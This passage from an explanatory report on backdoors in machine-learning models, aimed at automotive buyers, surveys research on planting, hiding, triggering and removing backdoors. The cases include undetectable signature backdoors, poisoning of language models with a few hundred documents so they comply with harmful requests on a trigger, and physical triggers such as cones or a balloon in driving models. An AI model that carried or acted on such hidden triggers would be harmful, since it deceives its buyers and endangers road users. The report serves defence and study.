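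An auditor could detect this only by distinguishing the tampered vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones. That is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that at least one of two standard versions of the lattice problem is too hard for any polynomial-time quantum algorithm. A similar construction works for one-hidden-layer networks with random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It relies instead on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse signal planted in random data (sparse PCA).

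The tampering affects only the random numbers, so a supplier could prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model. The buyer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself, but this approach mainly suits buyers who hire a supplier for its computers rather than its expertise.

The key to this backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. The trigger is always the same vector, so anyone who obtains an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to recover the trigger and reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs that work better than the attacker's own.

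Their own construction does give an advantage, and it works in deep networks. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor, because the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution. The price is a set of restrictions:

- The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers must roughly preserve differences between inputs, neither magnifying nor shrinking them much.
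- The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The effect also differs in that the attacker can make an unusually large change to an input while barely changing the output, which could hide something from a detector. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated this on small pictures of clothing. They also discuss an earlier approach that covers some language models by scrambling programs with indistinguishability obfuscation. They consider it far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits.

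### Do the 2026 lattice results matter?

The new quantum attack on certain lattice problems that Anthropic reported in November 2026 does not undermine the 2022 backdoor proof. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, which several encryption standards use. The proof concerns arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. The attack also takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time, and the proof rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

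Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The theorem about query access is even less vulnerable to attacks on lattices, because an attacker can use any secure signature scheme, including one not based on lattices.

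### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their simplest method applies when the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at a point x. The defender picks two random points on a line through x, gets the model's answers there, and extrapolates to estimate the correct output at x. Each of the two points, taken alone, is uniformly random, and the attacker cannot have corrupted many such points because the model had to stay accurate on average. The defender repeats the procedure with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

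Another method, which also doesn't need the weights, rebuilds the whole model. It works when the correct labels are close to a function with only strong Fourier components, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which components matter, then measures their sizes on clean data. The rebuilt model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

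Both methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can easily check with random samples. They also require uniformly distributed inputs and correct answers that follow one of the simple forms (the linear method extends to polynomials). The buyer generally has to assume this, and for road scenes it is false. Uniformly random pixels look like static, and whether a frame contains a pedestrian is far from a linear function of its pixel values. Extrapolation also magnifies errors, so for an input of six million values, the basic linear method needs a model with an error about 120 million times smaller than the buyer will accept in the result.

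Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because if the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting fresh labelled examples, and the buyer might as well train a new model.

The 2022 paper proposed a less demanding defence, which averages the model's output over many noisy copies of the input. This can cancel a trigger that is small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a larger one. A sticker greatly changes thousands of pixel values, so noise heavy enough to cancel it would probably obscure the scene. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reject this defence for malicious models because an attacker can corrupt the answers for all inputs close to a given one.

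### Why this does not settle the matter for driving models

The undetectability theorems prove that a capable attacker can build certain backdoors that no efficient auditor will find, but not that the backdoors people actually plant are of this kind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect data poisoning to fall short of their definition of undetectability, because it tends to leave statistical traces that earlier researchers had learned to find. Experiments have to establish how often real detectors succeed.

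The proofs that cover an auditor who has the weights also depend on knowing what weights without a backdoor look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs cover single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A model such as Alpamayo gets its weights from long training on video, and nobody can write down their distribution. The proofs therefore don't show that a backdoor in such a model would be undetectable, though an auditor would still have no clean reference to compare its weights against.

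The attacker also faces a physical problem with cars, because a signature has to reach the network almost exactly as written, and rain, glare, the lens and image processing can distort one on a sticker. Error-correcting codes would let the backdoor tolerate some of this distortion, but the signature design probably still suits digital inputs better, such as text sent to a voice assistant or a camera feed that an intruder can alter inside the car.

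Researchers are trying to close the gap between the proofs and practical models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two constructions from 2026 for modern image classifiers. One adapts the sparse PCA argument to pre-trained models, and the other hides the backdoor in a model's internal representations and withstood several defences in tests. Both offer weaker guarantees than statistical guarantees, and neither targets models that drive.

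## Experiments on whether a backdoor survives the buyer's own training

Engineers usually fine-tune, distil or quantise a downloaded model before putting it in a car, and any of these steps might destroy an unnoticed backdoor. Since 2017, researchers have tested this by planting a backdoor in a model, processing the model as a buyer would, and measuring how much of the backdoor remains.

These experiments mainly report two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary accuracy, measured without the trigger, is what a buyer would check before accepting the model. Even a model without a backdoor can have an attack success rate above zero. If there are ten equally common classes, for example, it puts about 10 percent of all pictures in the attacker's class.

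Most of the image experiments used small images, often 32 by 32 pixels, and added the trigger digitally. These experiments show whether the weights still contain the backdoor, but not whether a real sticker would activate it when seen through a dirty lens in the rain.

### A sticky note on a stop sign

In the traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, the attacker has full control of training. The buyer hires an outside company to train a sign detector and then checks only its accuracy. Using a dataset of 8,612 US road images, the researchers planted backdoors with three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

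A detector without a backdoor classified 90.0 percent of ordinary signs correctly. The backdoored detectors scored between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, so a buyer would have had little reason to reject them, yet they classified 90 to 94 percent of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign and photographed it. A backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This test used only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger could be a physical object.

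One experiment simulated a Swedish user who downloads a backdoored US model, keeps the layers that extract visual features, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The adapted model scored 74.9 percent on ordinary signs, slightly better than the 72.7 percent scored by a model adapted from one without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the first model's accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the second.

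The backdoor survived in a much weaker form. The attacker could make the Swedish model less accurate but could no longer choose which sign it would report. Gu and colleagues then amplified the backdoor's internal signal before releasing the US model, which lowered accuracy on images with the trigger to 45.1 percent. This also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 68.3 percent, a drop that a careful buyer might have noticed.

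The scenario assumes that people download models without checking them. The researchers found some support for this in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of pre-trained models. Twenty-two entries had no checksum. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, probably through an innocent mistake, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch.

### A clean classifier on a backdoored encoder

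*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) assumes an attacker with less control, who can alter an image encoder but has no access to the buyer's data or training. The buyer freezes the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains a small classifier on top of it with clean, correctly labelled pictures.

The classifier inherits the backdoor even though nothing is wrong with its own training. The altered encoder turns any picture containing the trigger into nearly the same numbers as a picture of, for example, a priority sign. The classifier has correctly learned to label those numbers "priority sign", so it gives the triggered picture the same label. Reviewing the buyer's dataset or training code would not reveal the fault.

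The table gives the results for German traffic signs in 43 categories. Jia and colleagues added backdoors to their own copies of the Google and OpenAI encoders. The versions that those companies released were not backdoored.

| Encoder | Accuracy with clean encoder | Accuracy with backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, trained on small photographs | 81.8% | 82.3% | 98.6% |
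| Google's, trained on the ImageNet photo collection | 76.5% | 78.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 82.4% | 82.1% | 99.3% |

With clean encoders, the same triggers produced the attacker's answer at most 5.5 percent of the time. Accuracy on inputs without a trigger barely changed or rose slightly, so comparing accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor. However, none of these classifiers is good enough for a car, and a production system would use larger images and much more training.

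One encoder could also carry several backdoors. In one test, the researchers used the same encoder to attack classifiers for traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects. The attacks succeeded on 93 percent of triggered signs and on all triggered pictures in the other two tasks. A carmaker that uses one encoder for both sign recognition and driver monitoring could therefore have a backdoor in each, with different triggers.

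The attack was less reliable than it appears from the table. It relied on an example picture of the target class, which the buyer's classifier had to recognise correctly. In a test with three pictures of trucks, one gave a success rate of 99.7 percent and the others 11.6 and 0.2 percent. An attacker can reduce this risk by using several pictures. The trigger also had to be fairly large. With the researchers' own encoder, the attack on traffic signs needed a white square covering about a tenth of the picture.

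### A backdoor in the network's design

Both of these attacks put the backdoor in the weights, which further training can change. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) instead put one in the architecture, which specifies the operations the network performs and how they connect. An extra connection carries the original picture past most of the network to a later layer. There, a few fixed operations fill the layer with large values when the picture contains a small checkerboard pattern.

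The experiments compared this with two backdoors in weights. One came from poisoned training data, as in BadNets, and the other from direct edits to the weights of a finished model. In each case, the attacker published a model for recognizing German traffic signs, and the buyer fine-tuned it on a smaller set of 3,158 pictures of Belgian signs.

The directly edited backdoor disappeared after one epoch (one pass through the training data). The backdoor from poisoned data faded gradually. The architectural backdoor remained however long the buyer trained, because it has no weights of its own for training to correct.

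The backdoor in the architecture survived even when the buyer discarded every weight. Bober-Irizar and colleagues reset all the weights of an object classifier with this architecture to random values, then trained it to recognise 12 celebrities. When the checkerboard trigger was present, accuracy fell to chance and the network labelled everyone as Will Smith. The two backdoors in weights had no effect after this retraining, as expected.

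In return for this durability, the attacker gives up the ability to choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the backdoor's design treats all output classes alike. Anyone who reads the architecture can also see the backdoor, since a direct connection from the input to a late layer is unusual. It would be harder to spot in networks designed by a search algorithm, which often have irregular connections anyway.

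This is one of the few model backdoors that a carmaker can catch with ordinary code review. The extra connection would be in the program that defines the network, not in a safetensors weights file. A buyer would probably remove the backdoor by writing that program from a published description, or find it by comparing the program line by line with a trusted copy. Neither is possible if the buyer receives only a compiled model from a tier-1 supplier.

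### When fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The Belgian experiment suggests that fine-tuning is quite effective against backdoors in weights. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argue this directly in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They tested fine-tuning against BadEncoder and five other attacks on image classifiers, assuming that the buyer has clean data and can change every weight. The table shows some of their results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and "blended" means the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture.

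| Backdoored model | What the buyer did | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder encoder, used for a new task | Trained only a new classifier | 99.8% |
| The same encoder | Fine-tuned the whole model for one epoch | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 classifier with a BadNets backdoor, adapted to CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned the whole model for 100 epochs | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier with a blended backdoor, kept on the same task | Fine-tuned the whole model for 100 epochs | 97.8% |
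| The same CIFAR-10 classifier | Fine-tuned with large, varying adjustments | 8.1% |

These results agree with those of Jia and colleagues. When the buyer froze the encoder, the backdoor survived almost perfectly. When the buyer let training change the encoder too, one epoch reduced the backdoor's success rate to close to the 10 percent expected from a clean model. In one combination of datasets, however, the success rate was only 0.2 percent even when the buyer froze the encoder and trained only the classifier.

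Training the whole model is not enough to remove a backdoor if the task stays the same, as the fourth row shows. This is probably because a model that already does its job well makes few errors on clean data, so further training barely changes the weights that hold the backdoor. A carmaker that buys a finished pedestrian detector and trains it further on images of similar streets faces much the same problem.

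The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, strongly affects whether a backdoor survives. In tests on models that kept their original task, at a rate of 0.0001, the backdoors still had high success rates after 100 epochs. At 0.001 they faded over that period, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one epoch, but ordinary accuracy fell. Sha and colleagues therefore alternated between large and small rates, which nearly eliminated the blended backdoor in the table and left ordinary accuracy at about 94 percent.

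The amount of clean data also matters. The alternating method cut the blended backdoor's success rate to 4.4 percent with a fifth of the original training data, but the rate stayed at 95.4 percent with a tenth. Raising the maximum learning rate made up for the missing data in most cases, but it reduced that classifier's ordinary accuracy from 91.9 to 88.1 percent.

Ordinary engineering practice tends to help a backdoor survive the buyer's training. Developers often have little data of their own, as with NVIDIA's 60 mining scenarios, and they make only small changes to a pre-trained model so that it keeps its existing abilities. A high learning rate might remove the backdoor, but it could also make the model drive worse.

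A cleaned model also relearns a backdoor quickly. After fine-tuning had removed a BadNets backdoor, the researchers restored it in two epochs by training on data that was 10% poisoned, whereas a model that had never been backdoored took seven epochs to reach a similar attack success rate. This matters to a carmaker that cleans a supplier's model and then keeps taking training data from the same supplier.

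Fine-tuning the whole model does not guarantee safety either. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison-then-Hide* that an attacker can hide a backdoor that appears only after a buyer fine-tunes the model on clean data. A buyer who tests the downloaded model therefore also needs to test the fine-tuned version.

### Distillation

Distillation should remove backdoors more reliably than fine-tuning. The student model usually starts with its own weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs on inputs the buyer selects. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, nothing activates the harmful behaviour in the teacher.

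Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested distillation as a deliberate defence against a backdoored encoder supplied by an attacker. The defender fine-tuned the encoder on a clean 5 percent of the original training data, then distilled it into a student model with the same architecture. According to the study's summary, this reduced the attack success rate from 80.87 to 27.51 percent and lowered accuracy by 6.35 percentage points.

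Those two success rates are not comparable, because the first is an average over two kinds of attack and the second covers only BadEncoder. BadEncoder's success rate before the defence was about 99 percent, so the actual reduction was larger than the summary suggests.

The next table shows the BadEncoder results for the best type of student, which the defender first trained briefly on clean data. Ordinary accuracy is in brackets.

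| Encoder | Traffic signs | House numbers | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 98.6% (82.3%) | 99.1% (69.3%) | 99.7% (76.2%) |
| After fine-tuning only | 5.2% (78.3%) | 37.1% (57.0%) | 22.5% (68.9%) |
| After fine-tuning and distillation | 5.1% (75.4%) | 28.5% (63.9%) | 12.2% (67.2%) |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the teacher. For traffic signs, distillation added almost nothing and lowered accuracy by another three points. It helped more on the other two tasks, but the model still gave the attacker's answer for more than a quarter of the house numbers containing the trigger.

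Han and colleagues also tried three newer attacks. Distillation reduced the success rate to around 10 percent for two of them, but only from 52 to 41 percent for the third, which ties the trigger closely to legitimate visual features. A larger trigger was also harder to remove in one of the tasks, which involved everyday objects. When the trigger was a square covering about a fifth of the picture, 36 percent of attacks in that task still worked.

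A carmaker that distils a model to save memory, by contrast, does not normally try to clean the teacher first, and its student is much smaller and may have a different architecture. The student might lack the capacity for a rare behaviour that the training clips never show, or it might copy the teacher's internal signals closely enough to inherit it. The encoder experiments do not show which is more likely.

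Research on language models offers some evidence about distillation with an untreated teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably pass from teacher to student, but that an attacker who could anticipate the buyer's distillation data could design one that did. An attacker could plausibly anticipate the data used for a driving model, because many developers use the same public datasets and a supplier may recommend data for use with its model.

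Poisoned distillation data can also give a student model a backdoor, even when the teacher is clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) poisoned only the images that the buyer used for distillation, and the student acquired a strong backdoor while keeping competitive accuracy on clean images. The clips that a carmaker uses for distillation therefore need as much protection as the model file.

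Developers of driving models already use distillation, which the survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) covers, but no one seems to have published an experiment testing whether a backdoor planted in a large driving model survives in a model distilled from it. Distillation probably removes some simple backdoors, but a carmaker cannot count it as a security measure until someone runs that experiment.

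### Quantisation

Quantisation changes every weight slightly, but it does not disrupt a simple backdoor in a small classifier. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted BadNets backdoors in models that classify German traffic signs and everyday objects, then quantised the models without further training. The attack still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time at 8 bits and more than 90 percent at a simulated 4 bits.

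This is not very surprising, because engineers choose quantisation methods that preserve a model's behaviour, and a strong backdoor is part of that behaviour. Quantisation also hampered the scanners in the study, none of which detected the backdoor at 8 bits.

Results were more mixed for more complex models. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) examined vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, after an attacker had edited their weights. Across the models tested, quantisation either left the backdoor in place or ruined the model. In one model, the backdoor still worked 96 percent of the time at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but the model's answers to ordinary questions also changed badly.

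The unedited versions remained usable at both precisions, so the edits had made the weights unusually fragile. If a model becomes unusable when quantised but its published parent does not, that is a modest warning sign for buyers, and someone should find out why before trying another setting.

An attacker can also exploit quantisation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an earlier attack in which the backdoor is meant to stay inactive at full precision and switch on when the buyer rounds the weights. At 32 bits, the model's ordinary accuracy was roughly 83 percent, about the same as a control model's. At 8 bits, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Testing only the full-precision download could miss this backdoor even if the tester knew the trigger.

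An attacker who controls only the quantisation step can plant a backdoor even in a clean model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that does this by manipulating how the weights are rounded. Success rates reached nearly 100 percent at 8 bits without hurting the model's normal performance. A tier-1 supplier that sends a clean model to a contractor for conversion to a particular chip should therefore treat the returned file as a new third-party model.

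### A model that records the buyer's data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants to change what the car does. Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that an attacker can instead use a corrupted pre-trained model to steal the data that a buyer uses for fine-tuning.

Before releasing the model, the attacker alters some of its weights to act as traps. When a training example sets off a trap, the usual weight update writes a copy of that example into the weights and closes the trap, so later examples do not overwrite the copy. After the buyer finishes training, an attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can read the captured examples out of them.

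The researchers demonstrated this on two widely used models, one for images and one for text, and recovered dozens of training examples across several tasks. The recovered photographs were grey and slightly uneven in brightness but clearly recognisable, and some of the sentences were almost perfect. The traps reduced accuracy somewhat, but the image model still reached 83 percent on its new task. Some training runs failed when a trap did not close properly, and the published results come from runs that worked.

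The buyer in these experiments fine-tuned the whole model, which is also the best way to remove many ordinary backdoors. A trap in a frozen layer could not record anything, because training does not change that layer's weights. Feng and Tramèr left open whether the attack works with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

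Fleet recordings are an obvious target. They may show faces, number plates and the street outside a driver's home, and driver-monitoring cameras record the inside of the car. A few dozen captured frames would be a tiny part of a fleet's data, but the people in them would be identifiable if the images were clear enough. The demonstration stored reduced greyscale copies, so a distant number plate would probably be illegible, but a driver's face close to a cabin camera might still be recognisable.

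The attacker generally needs the fine-tuned weights to read the images. A carmaker might hand them over by sending the model back to its supplier for optimisation, or someone might extract them from a car's computer. Distilling the model before installing it should block the second route, because the distilled model has different weights. With access only to the model's outputs, the researchers could tell with certainty whether a particular example had been in the training data, but they reconstructed images only from a very simple network.

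Differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one example, offers some protection. Companies often choose a weak setting because they expect real attacks to leak much less than the theoretical worst case. With a corrupted model, the measured leak came close to that worst case. A carmaker that fine-tunes a model from an untrusted supplier would need a stricter setting, which would probably make the model less accurate.

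### Poisoned text in language models

An attacker may not need access to a model to compromise a cabin assistant. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where outsiders can publish or change pages. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models impractical to poison.

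Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. These were meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

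One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters. Without the trigger phrase, the models wrote normally.

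Something similar may hold for image encoders. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which 300 poisoned images among three million were enough to plant a backdoor. A supplier that collects captioned images from the web would be unlikely to spot so few poisoned ones by hand.

Gibberish from a voice assistant would annoy a driver but rarely be dangerous. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. In a second experiment, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger phrase. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

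In a third experiment, closer to what a carmaker might do, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests. The data also included poisoned examples that taught it to comply if the request included a trigger. Adding more clean data made little difference to the attack, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

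The equivalent in a car might be an assistant that normally refuses to unlock the doors for a stranger but agrees when it hears a certain phrase. Nobody has shown that 250 web pages could cause that in a commercial assistant. Such assistants have usually had much more training after pre-training, and should need separate authorisation to operate the locks. But a carmaker cannot assume that a few hundred bad examples from a contractor will be harmless just because the rest of its fine-tuning dataset is large and clean.

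## Experiments on attacks against driving models

Most of the experiments on fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation used models that classify small images. A driving model has to produce a path several times a second, and a wrong path may or may not cause a crash. Several research groups have planted backdoors in models that do at least part of this job. An experiment from June 2026 comes closest to what a carmaker does when it buys a model and trains its own software on top.

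### A delivery rider who vanishes

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) reports an attack on VaViM, a video world model that takes four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four. A separate action module, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of the future rather than from the camera images. If VaViM drops an object from that representation, VaVAM cannot detect it.

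The attacker can add clips to VaViM's fine-tuning data but cannot change VaVAM or its training labels. Each clip has eight frames, and VaViM learns to predict the last four from the first four. Shuai and colleagues edited an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the first four frames only. The last four still show the original scene without the rider, so VaViM learns that this kind of rider vanishes.

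Every frame the model learns to predict is therefore real footage. Someone who checked only those frames would find nothing wrong, but anyone who played a whole clip would see the rider disappear halfway through.

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of VaViM on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. One was trained only on clean clips. Poisoned clips made up 2.5 percent of each pass through the data for the second version and 5 percent (about 1,700 clips) for the third. The researchers then froze each version and trained VaVAM on top of it with clean driving paths. The BadEncoder experiments had the same structure, but here the buyer's own part, VaVAM, determines the car's path.

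In the main test, the rider appeared in all four input frames. The table shows how often the rider was missing from all four predicted frames, how often VaVAM planned to drive on when the car should have slowed or stopped, and how often both happened in the same clip.

| Version of VaViM | Rider missing from prediction | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
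| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

Even the clean version sometimes lost the rider through ordinary error. At 5 percent poisoning, VaVAM planned to drive on in about 93 percent of the clips in which the rider had vanished. VaVAM itself had no fault, like the clean classifier in BadEncoder.

The poisoned versions generated slightly more realistic video than the clean one, and their planned paths had about 9 percent less error on clips without the trigger. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model, so these differences probably come from variation between training runs. But a buyer comparing the three versions on these measures would have picked a poisoned one.

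The backdoor was less precise than an attacker would want. With a rider in blue, the 5 percent version lost the rider in 34.2 percent of clips and also planned an unsafe path in 24.6 percent. With a yellow bicycle, the figures were 39.9 and 31.4 percent. Shuai and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the backdoor responds mainly to the intended rider. But a model that loses a third of riders in blue might well fail a thorough test on cyclists and delivery riders, even if the testers never thought of yellow helmets. The researchers don't report how often the clean version lost the rider in blue, so some of these failures may be ordinary errors.

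The precision of these percentages depends on the number of triggered test clips, which the paper does not state. Its appendix lists 28 triggered validation clips for the 5 percent condition and 14 for the 2.5 percent condition. However, 92.5 percent is not a possible result with 28 clips, and eight of the nine rates in the table fit a test of 80 clips. The 95 percent confidence interval around 92.5 percent would run from about 85 to 97 percent with 80 clips, and from roughly 77 to 98 percent with 28. In either case, the difference from the clean version is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between 86.2 and 92.5 percent could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that doubling the amount of poisoned data made the model miss the rider more often.

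The criterion for an unsafe path also looks loose. A path counted as unsafe if it ended at least 1.0 units (presumably metres) ahead of the car, and a braking car could meet that condition.

The experiment covers one pipeline, one trigger and one camera, and the researchers edited the rider into existing footage rather than filming one on a road. VaVAM planned a path for each recorded clip but did not drive a car, and the researchers did not simulate what would have happened next.

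### Graffiti and a question in Chinese

Some driving models answer questions about a scene in words. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues planted backdoors in two such vision-language models, which receive pictures from six cameras around the car. The trigger combined graffiti, which an image generator painted onto walls and barriers in the pictures, with a question translated from English into Chinese. When both were present, the model was supposed to begin its answer with text that the attacker had chosen.

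The researchers also trained models with only one part of the trigger. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rates at 2.5, 5 and 10 percent poisoning.

| Trigger | Smaller model (235 million parameters) | Larger model (769 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and Chinese | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |
| Chinese only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |

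Graffiti contributed surprisingly little, given that the study's title mentions it. An attacker who could paint a wall but not choose the language of the question would mostly have failed, especially against the larger model. In a car, the developer's software would normally write the question, so an outsider could not control it.

The language trigger might be more of a problem for a model that a carmaker sells in several countries. A car in China could routinely receive questions in Chinese, so only the graffiti would be needed to complete the combined trigger. The backdoored models almost never gave the attacker's answer on clean examples (0.19 percent of the time on average for the smaller model and never for the larger). But the study does not report how often a model trained on the combined trigger gave that answer to a Chinese question without graffiti.

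All the success rates are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests only 20 triggered test examples. If so, even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The abstract's figure of 90 percent success at 10 percent poisoning doesn't match the tables, where 90 percent is the larger model's average over all three poisoning levels.

The backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones on BLEU, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference answer, and slightly lower on two similar measures. A buyer would have seen little cause for concern in these scores. The experiment covered only text answers and did not connect them to a car's controls.

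### Triggers on a real road

Both 2026 studies added their triggers to images digitally. On a road, an object appears to change size and shape as the car approaches, and the light may be poor. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) was the first study to test a physical trigger on lane detection. The trigger was two traffic cones near a lane boundary, one standing and one lying on its side. This arrangement looks harmless, and the researchers could not find it in common traffic datasets.

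In one experiment, researchers edited traffic cones into at most 100 of 3,626 training images and redrew the lane lines in those images. When cones were present, four types of lane detector trained on this data gave directions that were wrong by 18 to 26 degrees on average, compared with about 1 to 3 degrees for detectors trained on unaltered images. Altering 20 images was almost as effective as altering 100.

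In another version of the attack, the labels looked correct. The researchers altered ordinary road images so that they turned into different images, with cones, when the training software shrank them to the size the model needs. A correctly labelled image of a right-hand bend could become an image of a left-hand bend with cones but keep its original label. A reviewer would notice the change only by looking at the shrunken images, and labelling firms usually work with the originals.

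The researchers then put a backdoored detector on a small unmanned vehicle. The detector mistook a right turn for a left turn, and the vehicle left the road and hit trees. This showed that a physical trigger could change how a vehicle steers, but a demonstration on one small vehicle provides little evidence of how often this would happen with a car.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) criticised earlier lane-detection attacks for using static scenes with fixed viewpoints. Liao, Cao and colleagues later tested an attack in more varied conditions. For *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), their team, which included engineers from the carmaker Changan, took 100 photographs of real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. The attack, which was meant to shift the detected lanes sideways, succeeded 57 percent of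 the time, compared with 74 percent for the same type of attack on the same type of detector using dataset images.

The trigger may explain part of that difference, because the dataset images used a patch of mud instead of cones. When the researchers added artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs, the success rate fell further, to between 45 and 49 percent. They had also poisoned 10 percent of the training data and knew which detector the victim would use, so the 57 percent rate applies to a well-informed attacker.

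Physical objects can also trigger backdoors in vision-language models used for driving. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon triggered an instruction to accelerate suddenly. The attack worked 89.5 percent of the time on one model and activated falsely in 1.1 percent of cases. The study's real photographs showed people holding the balloons, so a successful attack would have made the model recommend speeding up with a pedestrian in view.

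### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

BadDreamer was an *open-loop* test, in which the model plans a path for a recorded clip and the researchers judge the plan. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the path, usually in a simulator, and its movement changes what the model sees next. An open-loop test can exaggerate an attack's effect, because a model that plans badly once may plan well half a second later. It can also understate the effect, because small deviations may build up until the car is in a situation the model wasn't trained on.

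In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Bosch researchers Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving models without backdoors. They found no significant correlation between the error in a model's planned path, an open-loop measure, and its driving score in closed-loop simulation (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). The model with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. Open-loop scores that also check for collisions, progress and staying on the road predicted the driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Both samples are small, so neither correlation is precise.

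BadDreamer used this kind of path error to show that its poisoned versions still planned well without the trigger, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. It may still have some value, because all three versions in BadDreamer share a design. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also cite work from Waymo in which open-loop error tracked closed-loop failures among models of the same design.

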